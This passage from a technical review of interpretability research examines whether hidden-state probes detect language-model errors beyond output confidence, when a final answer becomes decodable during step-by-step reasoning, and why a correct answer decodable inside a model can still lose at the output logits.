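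Llama's gain was larger partly because the baseline used the text of the chosen option but not the rest of the response. Llama tends to explain its choice, while Qwen usually gives just a letter. When the baseline included the full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, or about 17% of the wrongly ordered pairs. Removing the probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline raised the gain but lowered the final AUROC, so a large gain can be a sign of a poor baseline.

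Improving the probe made little difference on the open-ended task. Li and colleagues restated each identifier as a claim that it exists, which raised the AUROC of Qwen's hidden state from 0.944 to 0.978 but raised its gain only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

Results on code are similar. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) mainly studies diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it token by token. For one of these, DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.842 and that of a score based on output entropy was 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes token by token, the probe's AUROC was 0.677 and that of the completion's log-probability was 0.703.

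### How much of a probe's signal is output confidence?

To estimate the overlap directly, Carmichael trained a linear probe in each of 14 models from six families to predict the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. Carmichael then measured the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, before and after controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the hidden state. The controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289 in the smallest GPT-2, and by an average of 60.3% across the 14 models (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

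The removed part is information that is easier to get from the output. The probe is not wrong to pick it up, because the output probabilities are computed from the hidden states. The remainder may still contain some output information. Also controlling for the entropy of the output distribution reduced the GPT-2 figure to 0.211.

The 60.3% figure does not apply directly to question answering. Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next token in a text, so it can be high simply because many continuations were reasonable.

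Some models kept much more of the signal than others. Among the Pythia models, which use the same training method and nearly the same data, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had a remaining correlation of about 0.10, while six other designs had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. In one of the three runs, Pythia 1.4B, the correlation reached 0.314 early in training but fell to 0.106 by the end, even though the model's predictions kept improving.

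Training seems to affect how much of this signal a monitor can read at least as much as architecture does, although Carmichael concludes that architecture determines it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet their correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. Within Pythia, the number of layers and the number of heads change together, so the results can't show which matters.

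These differences may not carry over to other measures of correctness. Llama 3.1 8B has almost no remaining signal by Carmichael's measure, but its instruction-tuned version had the larger multiple-choice gain in Li and colleagues' tests.

Carmichael also applied the probe to three question-answering datasets without retraining it. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of cases, the errors caught only by the probe typically made up 10.9 to 13.4% of all errors. This is little better than random flagging, if at all. For example, if the monitor catches 35% of errors, flagging a random fifth of the cases would catch a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13% of all errors. Carmichael computed this random baseline only for ordinary text in GPT-2, where it was 13.0%, compared with 14.9% for the probe.

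### Which controls does a sound test need?

Testing this requires a baseline trained on the text of the question, like the one Kazei used, and also on the answer if the probe has access to it. For longer reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a baseline of eleven text features, including the number and length of sentences and how often the model goes back over a step, because such features also predict whether the answer will be right.

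The comparison also needs a confidence baseline fitted on the same labels as the probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters, although it tests for sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics problems rather than correctness. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a word-frequency classifier, but only 0.033 higher than that of a fitted entropy score (95% interval for the difference, −0.074 to 0.141).

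*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) predicted correctness from internal states with about 75% accuracy, but its only baselines were always guessing the more common outcome and asking the model how confident it was. For most of the models, logit lens features did about as well as raw hidden states or better. This suggests that much of the signal concerns the answer the model is about to give.

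A probe can do well on average and still fail on confident mistakes, the ones a confidence monitor misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) therefore compares the probe and the output on the half of the items where the model is most confident. On some datasets, the models were right on about 74 to 83% of these items, which left little for a probe to add. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe was much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but it did not detect wrong answers that the models gave consistently.

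All the classifiers have to use the same training and test questions, and every answer to a given question must stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise a probe can recognise a question it saw in training. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this mistake inflated earlier results on the same model. Kirin had also combined 24,576 numbers from the hidden states with a few surface features and then compressed them together. The surface features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe relied almost entirely on the hidden states. Li and colleagues avoided this by reducing the hidden state to a single score before combining it with the other scores.

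Finally, the researcher should repeat the training with shuffled labels. Carmichael's probe on GPT-2 had a remaining correlation of 0.292 with real labels and an average of 0.014 with shuffled ones, so its success does not come only from having many parameters to adjust. But this test cannot rule out a probe that detects only confidence or difficulty, because shuffling breaks their link to the labels too.

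### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

They don't. Gekhman and colleagues rank different answers to one question, while Li and colleagues rank responses to many different questions. A score can do well at one of these tasks and fail at the other.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten samples and a hard one in one of ten. Suppose also that every answer to the easy question gets a score of 1 and every answer to the hard one gets 0. The 10 right and 10 wrong answers form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The score orders 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and 18 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90. But K is 0 for both questions, because the score never ranks a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question.

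Kirin used a probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a 2.6-billion-parameter model's reasoning to predict whether its answers to logic puzzles would be correct. Across puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, almost the same as the 0.681 for a baseline of token probabilities and facts about the puzzle. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase just included zero. However, in 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

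That result is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge than it seems, because a simple classifier that used the words of the same 48 tokens got 75%. The probe picked up more than difficulty on the puzzles, but much of what it found was already in the visible text. On grade-school maths problems, the probe was right in only 53% of the same-question pairs, which is consistent with chance.

Training the probe on a different model's hidden states is another way to separate a question's difficulty from what is particular to one model. If models tend to fail on the same questions, the other model's states will predict the first model's errors almost as well as its own states do. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

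That result supports a modest version of the hidden-knowledge view, limited to facts. It also makes it hard to treat the 40% gap as a measure of how much hidden knowledge models have, because that figure is a relative improvement over output scores, which involve no training. The gains over a trained baseline are a better guide to how well hidden states detect errors in practice.

A more decisive experiment would train a baseline on output signals to rank the answers Gekhman and colleagues collected. The baseline would combine P(True), the generation probability, agreement among the samples and the text of each answer, and the experiment would then add the probe. If the probe's advantage mostly disappeared, the knowledge was available in the output. If the advantage remained, particularly for answers the model never generated, that would be much stronger evidence that the knowledge was hidden.

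## When does the final answer become readable during step-by-step reasoning?

A probe can often read a model's final answer to an easy question before the model writes any reasoning, but when a problem needs several steps of computation, the answer may become readable only in the last step or two. Even then, the probe may be detecting the candidate answer the model is about to mention, so a readable answer does not by itself show that the model has settled on it.

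Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A short answer has one answer position, but a chain of thought can have thousands of positions and often names several candidates. Suppose a model is working out who won a race and writes "Ben can't have won, because he finished behind Carla". Just before "Ben", the hidden state has to favour "Ben" as the next token, even if the final answer is "Carla". Everything the model writes also becomes input for later positions, so the hidden state there may contain an answer simply because the text already states it.

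### Easy questions and multi-step problems

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes on the hidden state at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before any reasoning, to predict which of two answers the model would eventually give. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Deduction was also where reasoning generally helped most, so the answer was harder to predict when the model still needed to work it out. For example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%.

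In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They cut the reasoning off at various points and made the model answer immediately, a method called forced answering. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the same partial reasoning. On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, both methods were accurate from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved gradually.

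Linear probes on single tokens scored near chance at every layer of these models. Attention probes, which combine the hidden states of earlier tokens using learned weights, could decode the answer from the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. Cox and colleagues could use a single token because they always probed the same one, but when a probe has to work anywhere in a long text, the answer may not be stored at the current token.

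Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of an answer that becomes readable late, in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. One of their tasks asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to reason through such tasks and fitted a probe, a small network that predicts the final answer from each hidden state. After the model had counted all but the last digit, the probe gave the correct final answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. One more digit can always change even to odd, so the probe could have succeeded earlier only if the model had worked out the total ahead of its written count.

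The answer could be read best from layers between the middle and the end of the stack, and Xu and colleagues used layer 21 of 28 for this model and layer 48 of 64 for Qwen3-32B. They found an early signal on knowledge questions, but on almost every task, answers read from it were less accurate than those Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning. They call the signal a vague gist, though a better probe might recover more.

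### The final answer or the next mention?

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether probes confuse the final answer with the next candidate mentioned. They used artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once, in the same role, so that surface cues don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. In its correct solutions, they took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the reasoning had not yet named the right one. They fitted two probes of the same design at that position, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and one to predict the final answer.

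The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that merely excluded the right one would score above ordinary chance. Han and colleagues therefore compare each target with its own chance level:

gap = (next-mention accuracy − 0.234) − (final-answer accuracy − 0.186)

At the last layer, the accuracies were 0.966 and 0.221. Results were similar at earlier layers, down to layer 20.

| Layer (of 32) | Next mention | Final answer |
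|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.204 | 0.173 |
| 20 | 0.906 | 0.212 |
| 24 | 0.946 | 0.196 |
| 28 | 0.966 | 0.204 |
| 32 | 0.966 | 0.221 |

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 for the next mention and 0.240 for the final answer. High accuracy for the next mention is expected because the late layers prepare the next token. The near-chance accuracy for the final answer matters more, because it shows that a probe can read a candidate clearly when the eventual answer is barely readable, if at all.

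The same effect can make the model seem to decide just before the conclusion. The final-answer probe scored 0.182 sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 0.857 one token before, and 0.389 two tokens after. A researcher who measured only the peak could think the model was choosing its answer when it was preparing to write a name.

### Could the probe have missed the final answer?

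Han and colleagues tested the probe's sensitivity by adding the correct candidate's embedding to each hidden state and refitting the probe. Accuracy was 0.221 with nothing added, 0.249 with a thirtieth of the embedding, 0.317 with a tenth and 0.975 with the full embedding. Any natural signal along that direction was therefore weaker than the smallest amount they added.

This check assumes that the planted direction resembles how the model encodes its answer. The probe compares hidden states with candidate embeddings, so it is well suited to detecting an added embedding, but the model may encode its answer differently. The check also worked less well on a public logic benchmark, where the probe could not detect the one-tenth dose. Larger probes with up to 6.3 million parameters did not find the answer in the puzzles either, but Han and colleagues tried those only on hidden states from before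 the reasoning.

The final answer may also have been unreadable because the model had not worked it out yet. Qwen3.5-4B needs to reason through these puzzles, and the chosen positions come before any mention of the right candidate. This explanation would agree with what Xu and colleagues found on counting.

In another setting, the model's final answer was easier to read than the next option letter it would mention. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and applied an attention probe to all the reasoning so far. At layer 22, the probe's accuracy above baseline was 0.628 for the final letter and 0.230 for the next letter mentioned. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, accuracy for the final letter was already 0.402 above baseline. The probe tracked the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, it predicted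 the model's letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 12% of the time.

The difference between easy recall and multi-step work is a plausible explanation for the reversal, but the two settings also differ in model, probe and the positions tested. An attempt to vary the model and task separately failed because the next-mention probes did not train reliably on the puzzles. The size of the reversal also needs careful interpretation, because the next letter keeps changing during a response and is therefore harder to predict than the final letter, which stays the same.

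### Can a probe detect correctness before any answer appears?

The correctness probes used on short answers also work during reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the reasoning of six models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged the pieces so that each chunk contained an intermediate answer. Another model marked those answers right or wrong. A small probe, often linear, predicted these marks from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk.

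For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the logic puzzles ranked answers to the harder AIME maths problems well (AUROC 0.81), but its probabilities were badly off (calibration error 0.31).

Zhang and colleagues also read hidden states partway through a chunk, before the model had written its next answer. On the competition problems, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% at the halfway point and 74% just before the end, compared with a peak of 79%. Later chunks follow earlier answers to the same problem, so the probe could be using information about those answers or about the problem's difficulty.

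Kirin's study of looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token, tried to exclude stated answers. An earlier version of the test used everything up to the line "FINAL ANSWER", but an audit found that 56% of responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens and dropped responses in which a detector found an answer. On a first set of logic puzzles, hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the written tokens.

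That baseline was weak. The length of the prompt and the number of proof steps alone gave 0.686. DeBERTa, a separate language model fine-tuned on the same visible text, reached 0.770, slightly better than the probe. But DeBERTa was less dependable. When Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the hidden-state probe rose to 0.777.

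Kirin also found a likely reason for the probe's success on a second set, which paired right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. In 78% of the pairs, the wrong response committed to an answer earlier than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. It may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer too soon, which is useful for predicting errors but is not the same as recognising a wrong answer.

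### Where in the layers does the answer appear?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens at every second layer to track the probability of the correct answer's token. This probability stayed near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and often jumped near the final layer. In 12 of 14 configurations reported with Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the increase came in the last 13% of the layers.

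Li and colleagues also report the right answer's probability at the final layer divided by its probability at the first. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this ratio reached 65,600 on maths problems but was below 1 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The large ratio is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how likely the right answer became. The probability could have risen from 0.001% to 65.6%, or from 0.00001% to only 0.656%.

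The late jump may show when the answer takes a form the unembedding can decode. Trained probes can usually decode the answer earlier, as the best layers in Xu and colleagues' work suggest. The measurement also tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model settles on a wrong one.

To test whether this signal affects the output, Li and colleagues changed the hidden state h along the answer token's direction d, scaled to length 1:

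h_new = h − α(h · d)d

Setting α = 1 removes the component along d. They tried values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. Values above 1 reverse the component's sign. For example, α = 10 turns a component of 2 into −18, which pushes the model away from the answer.

The table gives the share of questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B switched between a correct and an incorrect answer.

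| Task | 50% depth | 75% | 86% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph planning (ProsQA) | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Each figure comes from only 20 questions, so 55% means 11 questions. The peak is late for graph planning but at the midpoint for maths, which is evidence against a single layer where reasoning models settle their answers. Some outputs also broke down into repeated fragments such as "umpusumpus". In those cases, the model may have lost the ability to write the answer's name without changing its answer.

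### What can one call a decision?

A behavioural definition avoids some of these problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, and from then on the forced answer usually matched the final one. The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. These figures cover only responses in which reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence, since Scalena and colleagues dropped questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

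Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard maths problems. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of those after it. With 50% corrupted, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs. Corrupting half of the later numbers therefore still changed 28% of the answers, so the model was using the later text to some extent, although Scalena and colleagues conclude that this text has little or no influence on the answer.

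Cox and colleagues found even stronger evidence that an answer readable early can still change. On the anachronism task, their probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, yet replacing the model's reasoning with a misleading version flipped more than half of the answers in every model.

A signal that predicts which candidate the model will name next also probably doesn't represent a decision about the final answer. Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The next name switched in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The test was exploratory, and a separate attempt to steer the final answer failed even at the position where the model writes it.

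It seems reasonable to say that a model has settled on an answer once forcing it to answer gives the same result at every later point in its own reasoning. This test shows how the model would answer given the text it has written so far. It does not show that a hidden state stores a finished decision, or that different text could not change the answer.

A stronger claim would need evidence that changing the hidden state changes the final answer through the reasoning. Cox and colleagues came closest by steering along their probe's direction. This flipped answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length, although it had little effect in the one reasoning model they tried. But they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may only have made one answer token more likely at the end. Stopping it before the answer line would distinguish the two explanations,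 but they leave that experiment to future work.

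## Why can the right answer be decoded inside the model and still lose at the output?

The right answer can be decodable and still lose because the output step requires more than a probe does. A probe only needs some direction along which right and wrong answers differ. For the model to rank the answer first, the answer's first token needs a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, and each logit depends on one fixed direction, that token's row of the unembedding. In experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters, pushing the last hidden state along the right token's row usually gave that token the highest logit, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

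### Probes and the unembedding use different directions

A hidden state can contain the information needed to choose the right word while the model's unembedding still favours the wrong one. Early in its training, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher logit than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When researchers multiplied the same hidden state by the unembedding from the end of training, "are" got the higher logit (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Learning to Read Out*, calls information "available" once a linear probe can decode it, and "natively expressed" once the model's own unembedding favours the right token.

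In the Pythia models, the unembedding reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. He et al. also trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned, and the gap closed sooner in those where it learned faster. An immature unembedding therefore explains the gap well in early checkpoints, but probably not in finished models.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a different cause in a finished model. They showed Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from the stated premises, and asked for a YES or NO answer. The model answered YES every time. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the YES logit minus the NO logit did so with an AUROC of 0.89.

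The model's score for YES minus its score for NO was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for invalid ones too, so the model always answered YES. Subtracting one constant from this difference, fitted on other forms of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but the model was applying the wrong threshold.

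A constant cannot help when the logits rank the answers badly. On a second task, about an ant moving on a grid, the probe's AUROC for short paths was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the logit difference. For long paths, both were close to chance, which suggests the model had not worked out the answer.

### When does a right answer count as readable?

Open factual questions are harder to study because the right token and its competitors change with every question. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, apply two tests to the first token of the right answer. The token passes the "read" test if it outscores decoys in the intermediate layers. The decoys are answers to other questions of the same type, such as other capitals when the question is about a capital. The token passes the "write" test if it has the highest final logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit.

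The experiments used 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short questions about entities of varying popularity, and eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt included three worked examples. The models got 14 to 28% of the questions right, which left 358 to 426 failures per model. A failure means the model's answer did not begin with the first token of the standard answer. In 2 to 5% of these failures, the model gave a right answer that began with a different accepted name, so the count is slightly too high.

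For the read test, Ruscio and Thompson scored tokens at layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network, using the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe trained to match hidden states to answer tokens. The right answer was readable in 23 to 42% of failures with the logit lens, 33 to 43% with the tuned lens, and 27 to 31% with the probe. It was readable with all three in only 10 to 16% of failures.

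A probe trained on randomly chosen answers still succeeded on about 10 to 15% of failures. Subtracting that leaves a real signal of 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model, but up to half of the original probe's successes may be due to chance.

The two tests also use different competitors. The right capital only has to beat the decoys in the read test, but in the write test it has to beat every other word, including all other capitals. An answer could therefore pass the read test and fail the write test even if no information about it is lost between the middle layers and the output.

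### How much support does the answer need?

Let h be the last hidden state after normalisation, W_a the unembedding row for the right token and W_b the row for its strongest rival. Ruscio and Thompson measure the answer support as the length of h along the right token's row:

s_a = W_a · h / ‖W_a‖

The token's logit is this support multiplied by the length of its row, and the selection margin is

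m = W_a · h − W_b · h

Suppose W_a = (2, 0), W_b = (1.5, 2) and h = (1, 1). The answer support is 1, but the answer's logit is 2 and the rival's is 3.5, so the margin is −1.5 and the rival wins.

Now raise the answer support to a target T by moving h along the right token's row. This increases the right token's logit by ‖W_a‖ for each unit of support. But the rival's row usually points partly in the same direction, so its logit changes too, by c = W_b · W_a / ‖W_a‖ per unit. The new margin is

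m_new = m + (T − s_a)(‖W_a‖ − c)

The rival stays ahead whenever this is negative. The amount by which it stays ahead is its excess.

In the example, ‖W_a‖ is 2 and c is 1.5, so each unit of support improves the margin by only 0.5. Raising the support to 3 changes h to (3, 1) and triples the right token's logit to 6, but the wrong token's logit is still higher, at 6.5. The two logits are equal when the support is 4. When it is 5, the right token's logit is higher, at 10 against 9.5.

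If c were 2 or more, no increase along this direction would close the gap. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves a stronger limit, that a token whose row lies inside the region enclosed by the other rows can never rank first, whatever the hidden state. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that such tokens are rare in modern transformers and found none in the two models it checked. Nearly every right token can therefore rank first for some hidden state, even if moving the hidden state along that token's row is not enough.

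### What happens when researchers add the missing support?

Ruscio and Thompson base the target for answer support on each model's own correct answers. With the median target, they give the right token in every failure the support it has in a typical correct answer. The table shows the share of failures in which the right token then ranked first, for this target and two others.

| Model | Readable by logit lens | Target: 25th percentile | Target: median | Target: 75th percentile |
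|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 63.7% | 84.9% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2% | 31.9% | 83.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 64.0% | 83.0% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.3% | 81.7% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2% | 80.9% | 90.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.6% | 76.5% | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 79.2% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 71.8% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

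At the median target, the edit recovered 83 to 92% of first tokens, compared with less than 1% for random changes of the same size. Lowering the rival token's support to its typical level in correct answers recovered only 3 to 8%, because another wrong token usually replaced the rival.

The edit uses the known right answer, so it is not a method for correcting a model. It shows that enough support along the right answer's row makes its token win, but not that a lack of support caused the original error. A random vector is also a weak comparison, since it favours no particular token. An equal push along a wrong answer's row would be more informative, and would probably make that wrong answer win about as often.

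In five Qwen3 base models, Ruscio and Thompson also report how often the original rival kept its lead at the median target.

| Qwen3 model | Right token wins | Original rival stays ahead | Full answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.0% | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| 1.7B | 56.9% | 42.8% | 22.1% |
| 4B | 75.1% | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| 8B | 73.2% | 26.3% | 29.6% |
| 14B | 85.4% | 14.3% | 37.1% |

The first two columns of results add up to nearly 100%. In the few remaining cases, the right token overtook its original rival but a third token beat both. The excess condition predicted the rival's wins with no false alarms, but this doesn't independently confirm the condition, which restates the arithmetic of the edit. The condition is useful for sorting failures. In the smallest model, about half of the failures would need either more answer support than is typical or a weaker rival.

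### The normalisation error in the submitted version

In the version they submitted for review, Ruscio and Thompson reported that setting the answer support almost never changed Qwen2.5-3B's choice. In the October revision, doing so recovers 90.7% of the model's failures. The earlier code normalised the last hidden state twice, because the software had already applied the final normalisation to that state before returning it.

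The second normalisation pass rescales the vector and also multiplies each entry by a learned number. In the example, the normalised state is h = (1, 1). If the learned numbers are 5 and 0.71, normalising again gives (5, 0.71), and the logits change from 2 and 3.5 to about 10 and 8.9, so the token that lost in the model now appears to win.

The distorted logits gave the same top token as the real model in only 16% of test cases for Qwen2.5-3B, the lowest of the models, and 88% for the highest. With a single normalisation, the top tokens match in 96 to 100% of cases. Comparing reconstructed logits with the model's own output takes little compute and would have exposed the mistake.

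The error affected every margin and every edit in the submitted version. That version had also divided the models into those limited by weak answers and those limited by strong rivals, a division the revision withdraws. The revision also changed the prompts and the selection of failures, so the correction may not explain all of the difference in Qwen2.5-3B. A smaller bug had counted empty replies as correct.

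### Why is the right first token often not enough?

In the eight main models, only 30 to 38% of the failures ended in a fully correct answer after the edit at the median target. The edit comes after the last layer and applies only to the first token, so it affects the rest of the answer only through that token. A first token such as "George" fits many people, and the model may go on to name the wrong one.

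With the edit, the Qwen3 models produced the right full answer in 21 to 37% of failures. The edited runs also restricted the first token to letters and digits, but that restriction alone gave 1.5 to 5.0%. The first token therefore helps, but in most cases the model could not finish the answer from it.

A model can also give substantial probability to the start of the right answer and still answer wrongly. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. Across nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the total was at least 0.2 in 16 to 47% of wrong answers, with higher shares in larger models. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a fitting first token but continued it incorrectly, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith.

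These figures probably overstate how often the models represented the right answer. As Yeom and colleagues acknowledge, the probability of "Adam" may have reflected the wrong answer, Adam Levine, from the start. The evidence is clearer when the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 but the model chose a first token that did not fit it. These cases make up 3 to 10% of all errors.

Some of those errors occur because the probability of the right answer is split among several names for it. In one example, the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13), "St" (0.12) and less likely variants had a total probability of 0.50, but the model chose "Mos", which had 0.31. A selection margin calculated from only one of the right tokens would make support for the right answer look weak.

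This splitting matters mainly in small models and in models without instruction tuning. In the largest instruction-tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability is on one token, but a wrong token has even more. The average probability of that wrong token rises from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it stays near 0.30. Instruction tuning seems to make large models concentrate more probability on one answer, whether or not it is right.

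### Are readable failures easier to repair?

The edit did not work better on failures where the logit lens could already find the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson paired each of these readable failures with an unreadable one that had a similar selection margin. The edit recovered 75 to 87% of the readable failures and 83 to 97% of the unreadable ones. In Qwen3-4B the difference was much larger, at 50% and 80%.

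The design of the edit explains most of this. In the Qwen3 models, readable failures started with more answer support than unreadable ones at the same margin. Since the edit raises both to the same target, it adds less to the readable ones.

In the earlier example, each added unit of support improved the margin by 0.5. Two failures could have the same rows and the same margin of −1.5, but an answer support of 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Raising both supports to 4.5 adds 1.25 to the first margin and 1.75 to the second. The margins become −0.25 and 0.25, so only the answer that was initially less readable wins.

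The results show that a readable answer may be losing to a strong rival rather than lacking support of its own. In the Qwen3 models, readable failures were about 1.2 to 2.5 times as likely as their matched partners to have a rival that stayed ahead after the edit. This doesn't show that readability makes an answer harder to recover, because an edit that added equal support to a readable failure and its partner would have improved both margins equally.

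Ruscio and Thompson also removed the right token's direction at the layer where the logit lens scored it highest. This lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits in the eight main models, while removing the same amount along a random direction did almost nothing. The signal found by the lens therefore does reach the output, as expected, since the lens and the final logits use essentially the same unembedding row. The right answer can also end with low support because late components suppress it, as happens in some counting tasks.

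### How much of the rival's lead comes from word frequency?

Some tokens have high logits for almost any question. To measure this, Ruscio and Thompson average the normalised last hidden state over all 500 questions, which gives h̄, and split the margin in two:

m = (W_a − W_b) · h̄ + (W_a − W_b) · (h − h̄)

The first part is the baseline, the margin between the two tokens in an average context. The second part is specific to the question. If h̄ were (0, 1) in the example, the baseline would be −2 and the question-specific part 0.5. The question would shift the margin towards the right answer, but by too little to offset the rival's baseline advantage.

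The baseline favoured the rival in 67 to 82% of failures. Its correlation with token frequency was 0.50 to 0.57, so common tokens tend to have a higher baseline than rare ones. Calculating h̄ from ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the questions lowered the correlation a little, but the baseline still favoured the rival in most failures.

Part of this advantage is a selection effect. The rival is defined as the wrong token with the highest logit, so tokens with a high baseline are more likely to be the rival. The rivals in a set of failures would tend to have high baselines even if baselines caused no errors.

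Earlier work had located frequency information near the output. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found it in the constant that the last normalisation step adds in GPT-2 and BERT. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) showed that the rows of the unembedding encode each token's average output probability along a common direction. The newer models that Ruscio and Thompson tested add no such constant, so the baseline has to come through the average hidden state. The token-frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found may contribute to it.

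In the Qwen3 models, removing the frequency direction from the hidden state recovered only 0.7 to 1.1% of failures, fewer than the 1.5 to 2.7% recovered by a random change, which suggests that frequency isn't the main problem. The removal often changed the model's choice of token, but rarely to the right one. Frequency accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the baseline (a correlation of 0.50 to 0.57). Removing its direction also weakens common tokens as a group without strengthening the right answer, so another wrong token can get the highest score.

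In the yes-or-no result, by contrast, one constant repaired most of the errors because the same two tokens competed on every question and the model favoured one of them by too much each time. With open questions, every pair of answer and rival has its own baseline, and thousands of other tokens can win if the rival falls behind.

### What changes when a different phrasing works?

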